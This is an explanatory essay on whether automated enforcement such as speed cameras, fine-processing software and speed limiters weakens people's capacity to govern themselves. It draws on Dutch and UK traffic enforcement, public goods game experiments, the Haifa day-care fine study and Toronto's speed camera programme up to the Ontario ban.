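# How automated enforcement affects people's capacity to govern themselves

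## What automated enforcement replaces

Automated enforcement uses cameras, filters and software to enforce rules, replacing some or all of the people who used to do that work. Speed cameras are the most familiar example. Online platforms also use filters to take down posts, banks use software to flag suspicious payments, and benefit agencies use computers to find and reclaim overpayments. Critics usually ask whether such systems make mistakes, discriminate or invade privacy. A less common worry is that citizens and officials who no longer enforce a rule themselves may lose the habits, skills, staff and powers they would need to enforce it, correct it or drop it.

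### One speeding offence, handled twice

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to a Dutch driver caught going 15 kilometres an hour over the limit before and after 1990. That year, the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large computer system to process them.

Under the old arrangement, a patrol officer noticed the car, stopped it and spoke to the driver. The officer could give just a warning if the driver seemed likely to take it seriously, and passing motorists saw this happen. Otherwise the officer wrote a ticket, which was legally an offer to avoid criminal proceedings by paying. If the driver did not pay, an official at the public prosecutor's office reviewed the case afresh and could raise the sum, lower it or drop the case. Drivers who still did not pay went before the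 subdistrict court, which nearly always imposed a fine. At every stage, it could matter whether the driver had a reason to hurry, had done it before or had put anyone in danger.

After 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and recorded the speed. Police clerks entered the data into a computer, and a new central collection agency sent out a fine without anyone making a decision. The fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit was fixed, whatever the circumstances. An official considered the case only if the driver appealed to the prosecutor, and few drivers did.

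The new system eliminated the roadside stop, and with it the conversation, the warning and the public reprimand. It also eliminated the prosecutor's review and, in most cases, the judge's. The process lost legal expertise too, because the agency's employees mostly entered data, verified addresses and sorted out payments that the computer could not handle. Some of this was due to the new law rather than the cameras. For example, the law ended prosecutors' power to reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Parliament could presumably have bought the cameras and kept that power. The old system was also weak at its last stage, since usually very little happened to drivers who ignored even the court's fine.

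### Three steps, and three degrees of automation

Enforcement means detecting a possible breach of a rule, deciding whether it is one, and imposing a consequence. Legal writers divide it similarly. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide it into surveillance, analysis and action. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, divides it into detecting, investigating and prosecuting. Enforcement is automated when a machine does at least one of the three steps without a person deciding the individual case. A handheld radar gun does not count, because an officer chooses where to point it and what to do about the reading.

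Discretion is an official's latitude to warn, excuse, prioritise or decline to act in a particular case. British police still have considerable discretion at the roadside. Hatton's *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, which the National Police Chiefs' Council issues to UK forces, lists options from words of advice, through a speed awareness course and a fixed penalty, to a court summons. Modest speeding near a school at certain times of day might justify a summons, while a similar speed on a well-lit road in fair weather might merit only advice. Hatton adds that cameras do not account for mitigating factors and now detect a significant majority of speeding offences.

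Police shortages, as well as discretion, kept the number of penalties down. In an earlier experiment, Hartzog and colleagues worked out what would happen if a system sampled a car's speed continuously and issued a ticket each time it exceeded the limit. During an hour's commute, a typical driver could run up over 500 tickets, although the route never had more than two police cars on it in a day.

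Automation leaves some discretion in place, since somebody has to choose the speed at which a penalty begins. The British guidance puts that point at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, and Hatton concedes that the published thresholds have created a "pseudo speed limit" in many drivers' minds. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, re-examined the Dutch traffic-fine system and judged that its software engineers had, if anything, gained latitude since 2000. But an engineer sets a rule for everybody in advance and never meets a driver, so the engineer practises a different skill from the patrol officer's.

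Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. In the mildest form, the machine flags possible offences and a person decides what to do about them. At Kent Police, in the south-east of England, staff view every camera offence they download, check that a second method corroborates the speed, and cancel the case if a prosecution looks unlikely to succeed. The police then post a notice to the vehicle's registered keeper, within 14 days according to Devon and Cornwall Police's *Notice of Intended Prosecution*, demanding the driver's name. Cameras on the major roads detect far more offences than the Kent staff can view, so the force commits to a funded minimum of about 250 to 300 a month for each camera scheme and exceeds it only when it has staff to spare.

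A human decision of this sort can involve little judgment. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* begins with Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after an AI system had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. People arrested and charged her, so formally the machine had only flagged her. Karanicolas notes more generally that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

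The Dutch fines go further, because a machine decides them and a person hears the appeals. Appeals may also become partly automated. *Justitia ex machina*, a case study by researchers who took part in the work, describes an AI system for processing traffic-violation appeals at a Dutch court.

The most extreme form of automated enforcement makes the breach impossible. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that several US states passed laws in 2025 requiring repeat offenders to fit a device that limits their car's speed. Illinois followed in June 2026 with a law that applies to drivers after two offences in a year, according to *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* (Miletich). *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* (Carscoops, 2026) describes how a judge in Virginia can now order the device. A court or a statute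 still determines which drivers must have one, but after that, detection, decision and consequence happen as a single event inside the car. A driver rushing a patient to hospital can explain the emergency to an officer, and perhaps to an appeal body, but a limiter will still restrict the car's speed unless its designers included an override. Limiters in every car would come close to complete enforcement, which penalises or physically prevents nearly every breach.

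### What a community could lose

A community's capacity to govern itself is its ability to enforce, adapt and withdraw its own rules. This capacity has four parts, and damage to each would look different.

| Part of capacity | In the case of speeding | What would count as evidence of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Peer sanctioning: ordinary people showing disapproval of, or penalising, those who break a shared norm | A passenger tells the driver to slow down; neighbours complain to a firm about its vans | People object less often than they did before the cameras came, including on roads that have none |
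| Official judgment: the skill of officials in deciding individual cases, and their practice in using it | An officer chooses between a warning and a ticket | Officials working unaided make more errors than their predecessors, or disagree more with one another about like cases |
| Organisational means: the staff, records, money and procedures that enforcement without the machine would need | Patrol cars, trained officers, court time | The agency cannot put enough trained people to work in a reasonable time, or no longer holds the records |
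| Political control: the power of citizens and their representatives to change, suspend or end a form of enforcement | A council raises the threshold or takes the cameras down | Such a decision stalls, or costs far more than it once would have, because of contracts, missing information or dependence on the machine |

A fall in the number of roadside stops shows that officers get less practice, but it does not by itself show that they have become worse at conducting stops. A council that keeps its cameras because voters like them is exercising political control, so its decision is not evidence that it has lost that control.

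### The worry as an argument

Put in steps, the worry goes like this:

1. Practice sustains capacity. People stay good at enforcing a rule, and stay willing to do it, by doing it.
2. Automation removes the practice.
3. Capacity then decays, and nobody notices, because the machine keeps compliance high.
4. The loss shows only when the machine fails or somebody withdraws it, which is when the community needs the capacity most.

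Part of this is commonly called deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, borrows a 1950s example in which a metalworker who files by hand becomes the operator of a filing machine and loses her technical knowledge as the machine takes over more of the job. Joh expects the same of police officers as machines take on traffic tickets, paperwork and even forming suspicions. Karanicolas fears that automation will erode the expertise on which regulatory agencies base their claim to public trust. Both are forecasts, and neither author measured officials' skills before and after automation.

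Step 1 is most plausible for official judgment and least plausible for political control, since a legislator can repeal a speeding law without ever having written a speeding ticket. If political control weakens, the cause must be something else, such as a long contract or a lack of staff to take the work back. Step 2 depends on the degree of automation. Kent's staff still look at each case they process, and the force's procedure lets officers deal with an offence by informal advice. A speed limiter prevents the offence, so it leaves no cases to practise on. If the worry is right, these capacities should erode most where machines prevent breaches and least where they only flag them.

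Steps 3 and 4 make the decay hard to detect. As long as the machine works, a community that has kept its capacity to govern itself will have the same compliance figures as one that has lost it, so a decade without trouble isn't evidence either way. An agency could test for the decay by giving its officers a batch of old cases every year and checking how well they handle them.

### The opposing view

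Defenders of automation argue that officials never had time for every case, and that routine breaches take up hours that could go to hard ones. Karanicolas, despite his worries, reports that a trial system at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which chose the sites for inspectors to visit, improved the detection of violations of a waste law by 47%. Those inspectors presumably got more practice at judging real breaches. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, by Young, Bullock and Lecy, likewise argues that AI can make official decisions cheaper, better and possible on a larger scale, though it raises serious concerns about fairness and about whether managers can keep control. But the freed hours may not go to hard cases, because a finance ministry may prefer to keep the savings. New recruits may also need the easy cases to learn on.

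The argument from bias has more evidence. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, studied the discounts Florida highway patrol officers give by recording a lower speed than the true one. Minority drivers got fewer discounts, and an estimated 42% of officers discriminated. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) followed 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida and found that minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to be cited than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, concluded that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement.

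*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) supports that by comparing camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with the racial make-up of the drivers on each road. On a street where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets but made up fewer than 20% of police stops, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*. As UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains, the camera figure is approximate because the researchers had to infer a driver's race from the census tract to which the ticket was sent, but the gap is still very wide. If roadside policing was partly discriminatory, a community has little reason to want that part of it back.

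The boldest claim is that consistent penalties build a habit of compliance. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, come closest to testing it. Nearly a third of the Florida patrol's speeding tickets record a speed exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the point where the fine jumps by $75, and fewer than 1% record 8 or 10. By comparing strict and lenient officers on the same beats and shifts, they estimated that an extra $125 on the fine cut a driver's chance of a new traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. Both sets of drivers faced identical penalties for future offences, so the difference came from the experience of being punished. Removing officers' discretion altogether would lower reoffending by about 2.2%, partly because officers tended to be lenient with the drivers whom a full fine would have deterred most.

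This counts against the idea that an officer's leniency is generally wise, at least if safety is the aim. (Goncalves and Mello leave open whether officers had a legitimate aim of their own in saving the heavy fines for the worst drivers.) It is weaker evidence about habits, because human officers issued all the tickets and were still patrolling the following year. It is unknown whether the improvement would outlast enforcement. Some experiments suggest it might not, because they found crowding out, in which an outside penalty or reward lowers voluntary compliance or peer sanctioning.

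### Worse than before?

If speeding rises after a city removes its speed cameras, deterrence alone could explain it, since drivers who slowed down to avoid fines would speed up once the fines stopped. The rise therefore doesn't show that the cameras had weakened drivers' self-restraint.

The test for erosion is whether people do worse after automated enforcement ends than they did before it began. Suppose 40% of drivers broke the speed limit before cameras were installed and 15% did so while the cameras ran. If the share returns to 40% after the cameras are removed, they worked while they were there but had no lasting effect. If it settles at 25%, some habit of compliance has survived. If it rises to 55%, something that used to restrain drivers has gone. Speeding rises above 15% in all three cases, but only the last is a sign of erosion.

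Other things change over the same years, so the baseline needs a correction:

erosion = (level after withdrawal − level before automation) − (change over the same period in similar places that never automated)

If speeding on comparable roads without cameras rose from 40% to 50% over the same period, then 10 of the 15 extra points have nothing to do with the cameras, and erosion accounts for at most 5. The timing of the measurement also matters. A burst of speeding in the first week may only be drivers celebrating, and a police force that needs a year to retrain may look ruined after a month but recover later.

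The same comparison applies to the other parts of self-governance capacity, using error rates, staff numbers or the time a repeal takes instead of speeds. Each part needs its own measurement, because drivers could return exactly to their old behaviour even if the city's police had forgotten how to run a patrol. Often no one recorded the starting level, and some rules were never enforced by people, such as a platform rule that a filter has applied since the platform opened. For those rules, the best available comparison is with a similar community that enforces its rules by hand. This is weaker evidence, because the two communities may have differed from the start.

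## Experiments on outside penalties and peer disapproval

Experiments avoid the two problems that make erosion hard to measure in public life. Researchers can record how people behave before a penalty is introduced, and they can randomly assign similar people to groups that never face one. Economists and psychologists have used this method to test crowding out against a rival idea, the spillover of good habits, which holds that people who cooperate because of a penalty will keep cooperating where none applies.

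Most of the experiments use a public goods game, in which each player either keeps money or puts it into a common fund that benefits the whole group. A player always earns more by keeping the money, even though the group as a whole would earn more if they contributed it. People face roughly the same choice when they decide whether to pay taxes or obey a speed limit.

### A penalty that a computer imposed and then dropped

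*The perils of government enforcement* (Romaniuc, Farrow and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment most relevant to the worry about automation, because a computer penalised every player who contributed too little and later stopped doing so. The 156 participants, mostly students, were recruited in Montpellier, France, and played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided, without talking to the others, how many to contribute. A token kept was worth one unit of money. A token contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor was 0.6 units worse off than if they had kept it.

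payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contributions

When the penalty applied, the central computer also deducted 0.3 units for every token a player withheld.

| What the players do | Payoff without the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 each | 32 each |
| One keeps everything, three contribute everything | 44 for the free-rider, 24 for each of the others | 38 for the free-rider, 24 for each of the others |
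| All four keep everything | 20 each | 14 each |

The researchers deliberately made the penalty mild because real fines often are. A lone free-rider still earned 38, six more than by joining in, so a purely selfish player would have ignored the penalty.

After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could also send each of them between 0 and 10 disapproval points. The points cost nothing to send and took no money from the recipient. The order of players on the screen kept changing, so nobody could work out who had sent the points and retaliate.

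Every group played the first ten rounds with neither tool. The researchers then introduced the penalty, disapproval or both for rounds 11 to 20, and again for rounds 21 to 30. Disapproval alone raised average contributions from 5.4 tokens in the first ten rounds to 8.5 in the next ten. When the researchers added the penalty to disapproval for the last ten rounds, players contributed an average of 11.6 tokens, compared with 9.3 in groups that had disapproval alone. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the penalty did seem to stop contributions from falling towards the end.

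The main result comes from rounds 21 to 30, when two sets of groups played under the same rules, with disapproval only. Groups that had never faced the penalty contributed 9.3 tokens on average, while those that had faced it alongside disapproval in rounds 11 to 20 contributed 3.8.

Players who had lost the penalty sent significantly more disapproval points than players who had never had one, but low contributors responded less to receiving them. In groups that had never had a penalty, players who had contributed less than their group's average gave more in the next round if they received about 15 or more of the possible 30 points. In groups that had lost the penalty, low contributors did not give more even after receiving slightly over 20. Romaniuc and colleagues conjecture that players took the removal of the penalty as a sign that contributing no longer mattered much and that the objectors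 no longer had any authority behind them.

The result is striking, but the experiment has a weakness that matters for the argument about automation. The groups that lost the penalty had never used disapproval without it, because both were introduced in round 11. The experiment therefore suggests that peer disapproval may not work alone if it was introduced alongside a penalty. It doesn't test whether an established practice of disapproval decays once a penalty takes over, which is the usual order in real communities. Testing that would have required a fourth segment, so that groups had disapproval alone, then both, then disapproval alone again.

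The researchers also treat the penalty as purely symbolic because selfish players would ignore it. But it halved the cost of contributing a token, from 0.6 units to 0.3, and players who are only partly selfish might well respond to that. Some of the drop after round 20 could be deterrence wearing off, but that can't easily explain why contributions fell so far below those of the groups that had never had a penalty.

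### The same penalty with faces on the screen

In a follow-up with 196 participants, Farrow and Romaniuc (2018), in *The Stickiness of Norms*, replaced the disapproval points with photographs. In these groups each player's picture appeared next to his or her contribution from round 11 onwards, and nobody could send points. The average contributions, in tokens, were:

| Groups | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
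|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, never a penalty | 5.98 | 8.60 | 9.31 |
| Disapproval, with a penalty in rounds 11–20 only | 4.07 | 12.45 | 3.69 |
| Photographs, never a penalty | 5.45 | 7.75 | 7.40 |
| Photographs, with a penalty in rounds 11–20 only | 6.21 | 13.79 | 9.26 |

With disapproval points, contributions fell by 0.4 tokens between the first ten rounds and the last ten in the groups that had the temporary penalty, and rose by 3.3 in the groups that didn't. By the formula for erosion, the penalty left players contributing about 3.7 tokens less than they otherwise might have. With photographs, contributions rose by 3.1 tokens in the groups that had the penalty and by 2.0 in the groups that didn't, so the penalty left a gain of about 1.1 tokens.

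Farrow and Romaniuc had predicted such a difference. People who send disapproval points may need authority behind them to be taken seriously, but a player's worry about looking mean in front of others does not depend on authority. Besides seeing faces, though, the photograph groups had no way to object openly, and they seem to have played in Lille rather than Montpellier. The disapproval half of the table also appears to come from the original Montpellier sessions, although its averages are slightly different. It covers nine groups that never had the penalty and ten that lost it, so the harmful result rests on 19 groups in one laboratory. Nobody has yet repeated it independently in this form.

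### Whether people go on punishing

Participants in the Montpellier experiment could express disapproval for free. In real life, objecting usually has some drawback, if only an awkward moment, and people may be glad to leave it to the authorities. Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, tested this with 96 students in Bonn. Their groups of four played a similar game, but a player could pay one token to take three from another player. One version also had a "law" under which each player had a one-in-eight chance of being inspected and, if inspected, was fined 1.2 tokens for every token withheld.

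A law that raises contributions leaves less to punish, so a fall in punishment might only mean that people are behaving better. Kube and Traxler dealt with this by asking each player to decide on punishments for eleven sets of contributions, one real and ten hypothetical. Players did not know which set was real. This let Kube and Traxler compare how harshly people punished the same conduct with and without the law.

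People punished less when the law was there. Among students who played first without the law and then with it, the average punishment for the hypothetical cases fell from 0.84 points to 0.70. Students who started with the law also punished less than those who started without it, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. One likely reason for the fall is that the expected fine had already narrowed the gap between a free-rider and a full contributor, so the contributor had less to resent.

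However, the law raised average earnings by a third, not counting the cost of inspections. Contributions were 28% higher with it, at 15.1 tokens instead of 11.8, and players spent less money punishing each other. If peer punishment is expensive and the authorities can enforce the rules more cheaply, a community might reasonably accept some crowding out.

The other half of the students played with the law first and then without it. Punishment fell further when the law ended, from 0.69 points to 0.53, although it should have risen if peers had simply stepped back in. Kube and Traxler read this as a sign that people who have handed part of the punishing to an authority are less willing to take it up again. This is more direct evidence of a decline in willingness to punish than anything from Montpellier, but people may just punish less in the second game, since punishment fell by about 0.15 points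 between games in *both* orders. That explanation doesn't fit neatly either, because punishment under the law was almost the same whether students played with the law first or second.

Players still cooperated after the law was removed, but less than before. Contributions fell from 15.1 tokens to 13.1, which was still above the 11.8 of students who had started without a law. Average earnings barely changed because players also spent less on punishment.

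Nolan (2016), in *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms*, reached a more favourable conclusion about penalties and peer disapproval. In her laboratory study, 92 students believed they were playing in groups of eight, and the experimenter recommended that everyone contribute at least seven of their ten points. For one round, some students also faced a one-point charge for giving less. The instructions described the charge to some of them as a fee and to others as a punishment for breaking a requirement. All the students then learned of a player who had given only three points, and could send that player a message or an angry face, or pay to deduct points. Nolan also surveyed Massachusetts residents whose towns had voluntary recycling, compulsory recycling or charges for unrecycled rubbish. Across the two studies, people under a formal scheme felt guiltier about not cooperating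 and expressed more disapproval of those who didn't.

Nolan's results and those from Bonn are compatible if a penalty can both make a breach look more serious, which encourages people to disapprove of it, and make private punishment seem unnecessary, which discourages people from paying to punish. However, Nolan measured disapproval while the schemes were in force, so her results don't show what happens when a scheme ends. The survey is also limited because towns whose residents already cared about recycling may have been more willing to make it compulsory.

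### Good habits that carry over

The case for spillover rests on a theory of how people make quick decisions. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, argue that people pick up rules of thumb from what usually works in daily life. Where police and courts work well, cheating tends to leave people worse off, so they get used to cooperating and do so even when they could cheat without being caught. The theory doesn't predict that people will also get used to punishing others, because courts and police penalize selfishness but don't reward bystanders who object to it.

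The first survey measured 707 Americans' confidence in the police and the courts. Each participant also chose how to divide 30 cents with a stranger, and could then spend money to punish a player who had taken 15 cents from someone else. People with more confidence in the institutions gave the stranger slightly more, but did not punish noticeably more or less. A second survey, of 1,705 people, confirmed the link with giving, though confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how much people gave. The surveys also can't show whether confidence in institutions makes people more generous, since a trusting nature may lead people both to think well of the police and to give more.

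In the experiment that followed, 516 people played a ten-round public goods game in groups of three. Some groups played without any penalty. In the others, each player had a 5% to 20% chance of being inspected each round, and inspected players were fined if they had contributed less than the maximum. Inspections raised average contributions from 46% of the available points to 83%, and a 5% chance worked as well as a 20% chance. Everyone then played the giving and punishing games with new partners and no inspections. People who had faced inspections gave away 32.4% of their money, compared with 25.3% among those who hadn't. They spent 28.4% on punishing selfishness, compared with 25.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

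Central punishment raised later generosity, which contradicts any general claim that outside penalties make people more selfish. But the experiment can't establish that central punishment left peer sanctioning unharmed.

After allowing for the change in generosity, inspections had no statistically significant direct effect on punishment, but the results don't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Punishment started at about 25%, and the effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 6.6 percentage points to a rise of 8.2. The result also depended on the order of the games. When the punishing game came first, inspections made no significant difference to punishment. When it came straight after the giving game, people who had faced inspections punished more, perhaps because those who had just been generous felt freer to condemn somebody who wasn't.

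The researchers also took no measurement before the game began. As they acknowledge, they can't tell whether inspections made people more generous or whether ten rounds of unpunished free-riding made the other group meaner, and the same doubt hangs over the punishment figures. Most importantly, the players had no means of punishing each other in the first game, so there was no practice of peer sanctioning for the inspections to displace. The later test asked whether they would pay to punish a stranger. It did not ask whether strangers would mend their ways as a result, which is what failed in Montpellier. (Stagnaro and colleagues describe the Montpellier finding as a drop in peer punishment, but Romaniuc and colleagues reported that players sent more disapproval and that it stopped working.)

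It is unclear how long such a spillover lasts. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an older experiment in which contributions stayed higher for only a few rounds after a penalty ended. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared penalties with rewards and found that contributions did not drop straight back to their starting level when either ended. The effect of rewards lasted much longer. A community that wants people to keep complying after enforcement ends might therefore do better to reward good conduct, but automated systems such as speed cameras mostly penalize bad conduct.

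### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence for crowding out is a field study, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents there were charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) if they came ten or more minutes late. These centres cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

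Late pick-ups at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of 8 a week each before the fine to about 16 while it applied, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8. By the formula for erosion, each of the six centres ended up with roughly 12 more late pick-ups a week than it would have had without the fine.

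This experiment shows more clearly than any other on the subject that compliance was worse after the fine than before it. But compliance fell within weeks of the fine's introduction, and any manager could see it, whereas people who worry about automation expect a hidden decline. No machine took over any work either, since staff continued to note who was late.

It is also unclear what the fine damaged. Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine damaged a norm. On this account, parents had felt obliged not to exploit a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents continued to see her time as a service even when the price dropped to zero.

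The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected the centre to do, not their morals. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the small fine that the centre was lenient, and they still knew this after the fine was cancelled. If that is right, a vague threat had been keeping parents punctual, and the fine removed it. An agency that publishes the exact speed at which its cameras issue tickets runs a similar risk.

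Later work suggests the details of a fine matter a great deal. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child. Any of these features could explain the difference from Haifa. So could the lower initial rate of lateness, which was 0.6% of pick-ups in Asnières and roughly 5% in Haifa. The study compares one year with the next, without a group of similar centres that had no fine.

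Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*) and could not reproduce the result. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral judgement of lateness. These expectations are weaker evidence than the Haifa parents' actual behaviour, but the wider literature also tends to find that fines work while they are in force. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of the field, cites two meta-analyses in which punishments or rewards raised cooperation. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* found that even fines too small to deter a selfish player raised cooperation.

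### A weakly enforced quota in Colombia

In Haifa, the only alternative to the fine was the old arrangement. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) compared an outside rule with a way for people to govern themselves. The participants were 112 villagers in rural Colombia, most of whom knew the others in their session well. In groups of eight, they chose how many months a year, from none to eight, to spend gathering firewood in an imaginary forest. Gathering paid the individual but eroded the soil and spoiled everybody's water, a problem many of them faced in their own lives. The group did best if everyone gathered for one month. If all eight acted only in their own interest, each would gather for six months and earn about 24% of what was possible.

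All 14 groups began with at least eight rounds without rules or conversation, and they gathered for a little over four months on average. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five stayed silent but faced a government quota of one month. Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected each round and, if inspected, lost 100 points for each month over the quota.

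The quota cut average gathering to below two months in the first round, but gathering rose again as people learned how rarely inspections came. By the last three rounds it averaged 4.1 months, about where it had begun. Since the expected fine made gathering less profitable, a return to the old level meant that people were holding back less for the sake of others. The researchers measured this restraint by comparing each choice with the one that would have earned that player the most. Players gathered about 3.5 months less than their most profitable choice before the quota, but only 1.7 months less by the end. Average earnings over the last three rounds fell from 403 points before the quota to 366 under it.

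The groups that could talk cut their gathering from 4.4 months to 3.5 and kept it there, and their earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

Only five groups faced the quota, however, and members of one group held back even more under it than before. That group earned 641 points a round at the end, while the other four averaged 296. The quota crowded out restraint in most groups but seems to have strengthened it in this one, and the study doesn't explain why. The groups under the quota also couldn't talk, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of communication. A real village with an outside rule can still hold meetings about it. Because the quota stayed until the end, the study shows crowding out under a weak rule but didn't test what would have followed its removal.

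### From short games to whole societies

Experimental games can separate causes that are hard to distinguish in a real town. If neighbours complain less about speeding after cameras are installed, they may have lost the habit of complaining, or there may be less speeding. The Bonn experiment could separate these explanations because its players judged the same conduct with and without the law. The games also show that penalties sometimes weaken cooperation, but not always.

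These experiments are much less informative about how large or lasting an effect would be in a society. A session in Montpellier lasted at most about two hours, and the penalty applied for ten rounds. In Haifa the fine lasted only 12 weeks, with four weeks of counting afterwards. People who have lived with cameras for ten years might have lost more than these players did, or they might recover in a month or two.

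Most of the games were anonymous, which probably makes peer sanctioning look more fragile than it is. Neighbours and colleagues recognise one another and can talk, and in these experiments results were better when players could see one another's faces or talk. But the games may be too reassuring about people's willingness to object, because players in Montpellier could do so by typing a number, with no risk of an argument. Telling a real person to slow down takes nerve and some practice. Both could fade, and these experiments would not measure the loss.

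Unlike most automated enforcement, inspections were rare and random in Bonn, in Colombia and in Stagnaro and colleagues' study. The enforcers in Montpellier and Haifa caught nearly everyone, as a well-placed camera does, and those two studies had the worst aftermath. This may mean that complete enforcement does more lasting harm, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the Montpellier penalty did no lasting harm when players could see each other's faces. None of these experiments raised detection from rare to certain and then withdrew it, and none made it physically impossible to break the rules.

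None of these experiments compared a machine with a person imposing the same penalty. Romaniuc and colleagues used the central computer because they expected players to see the experimenter as a legitimate authority, and a human referee making the same deductions might have done the same damage. Their result is evidence about outside penalties in general. An AI system that could warn a player or accept an excuse would differ from both the computer and such a referee.

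Two changes in law suggest that the Montpellier mechanism can operate on a larger scale. Some Swiss cantons abolished a legal duty to vote that carried a fine of less than a dollar, and turnout fell significantly, according to a study that Romaniuc and colleagues cite. The fine was probably too small to explain the drop, so people had presumably taken the law as a sign that voting mattered. In Norway, Nolan notes, people reported objecting more to guests who smoked in their homes after the state banned smoking in public places, although the ban did not cover homes. Peer disapproval may therefore strengthen when a law is introduced and weaken when it is repealed. Neither case shows whether people ended up worse than they had been before the law existed, and the same question applies to Toronto's drivers now that the city has removed its speed cameras.

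## Toronto's speed cameras and their removal

Toronto began using speed cameras in 2020 and had to stop on 14 November 2025, when the province of Ontario barred its cities from running them. Researchers and city staff measured drivers' speeds before, during and after the cameras' use, though not always on the same streets. Their figures allow a rough version of the test for erosion.

### From 50 cameras to 150

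Ontario passed a law in 2017 that let cities use speed cameras in school zones and other "community safety zones". Toronto set up 50 mobile cameras in January 2020, two in each ward, and moved them to new sites every three to six months. It added 25 in 2023 and another 75 in early 2025.

The cameras automated the detection of speeding. According to the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (2025), provincial offences officers still reviewed the images before a penalty went out. But those officers saw only the images, a regulation set the penalty amount, and the vehicle's owner had to pay, whoever had been driving. Police officers also continued to ticket speeding drivers.

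The best evidence that the cameras worked comes from *The City of Toronto Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), which the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) carried out with Toronto Metropolitan University. After allowing for differences between roads, the researchers found that the cameras cut the share of drivers speeding by 45%.

Much of that effect seems to have come from the fines. The first cameras recorded speeds for more than five months before they produced any tickets, while signs warned drivers that enforcement was coming. At 18 sites on 40 km/h roads, about 49% of drivers were speeding before the cameras arrived, 45% during the warning period and 29% once ticketing began. Serious speeding fell sooner, with the share of drivers at least 11 km/h over the limit dropping from 14% to 8% during the warning period and then to 4%. But the first pandemic lockdown came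 during the warning period, so unusual traffic may explain part of the pattern.

### The case for the ban

Premier Doug Ford's government had itself allowed the cameras in 2019, according to Toronto Life's *The province sent Toronto speed limit signs to replace the speed cameras*. By September 2025 Ford was calling them a "cash grab" and threatening to ban them. In *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*, the Government of Ontario argued that cameras made life more expensive for drivers, and that speed bumps, roundabouts and raised crossings would prevent speeding in the first place. It said that one camera in Toronto had brought in $7 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) and that those in the nearby city of Vaughan had produced 30,000 tickets in three weeks. Choghri (2026), in *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*, reports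 that Ford also dismissed the evidence for the cameras as "a bunch of hogwash".

The city replied that the fines were meant to change behaviour and that the SickKids evaluation showed they had that effect. CP24 (2025) reported that Ontario's police chiefs sided with the city and added that cameras freed officers for other work.

The evaluation is good evidence against the claim that the cameras achieved nothing. But a camera can slow most drivers down and still raise a lot of money from the rest. The camera on Parkside Drive, where the limit is 40 km/h, issued more than 70,000 tickets worth $7.5 million, and vandals repeatedly cut it down.

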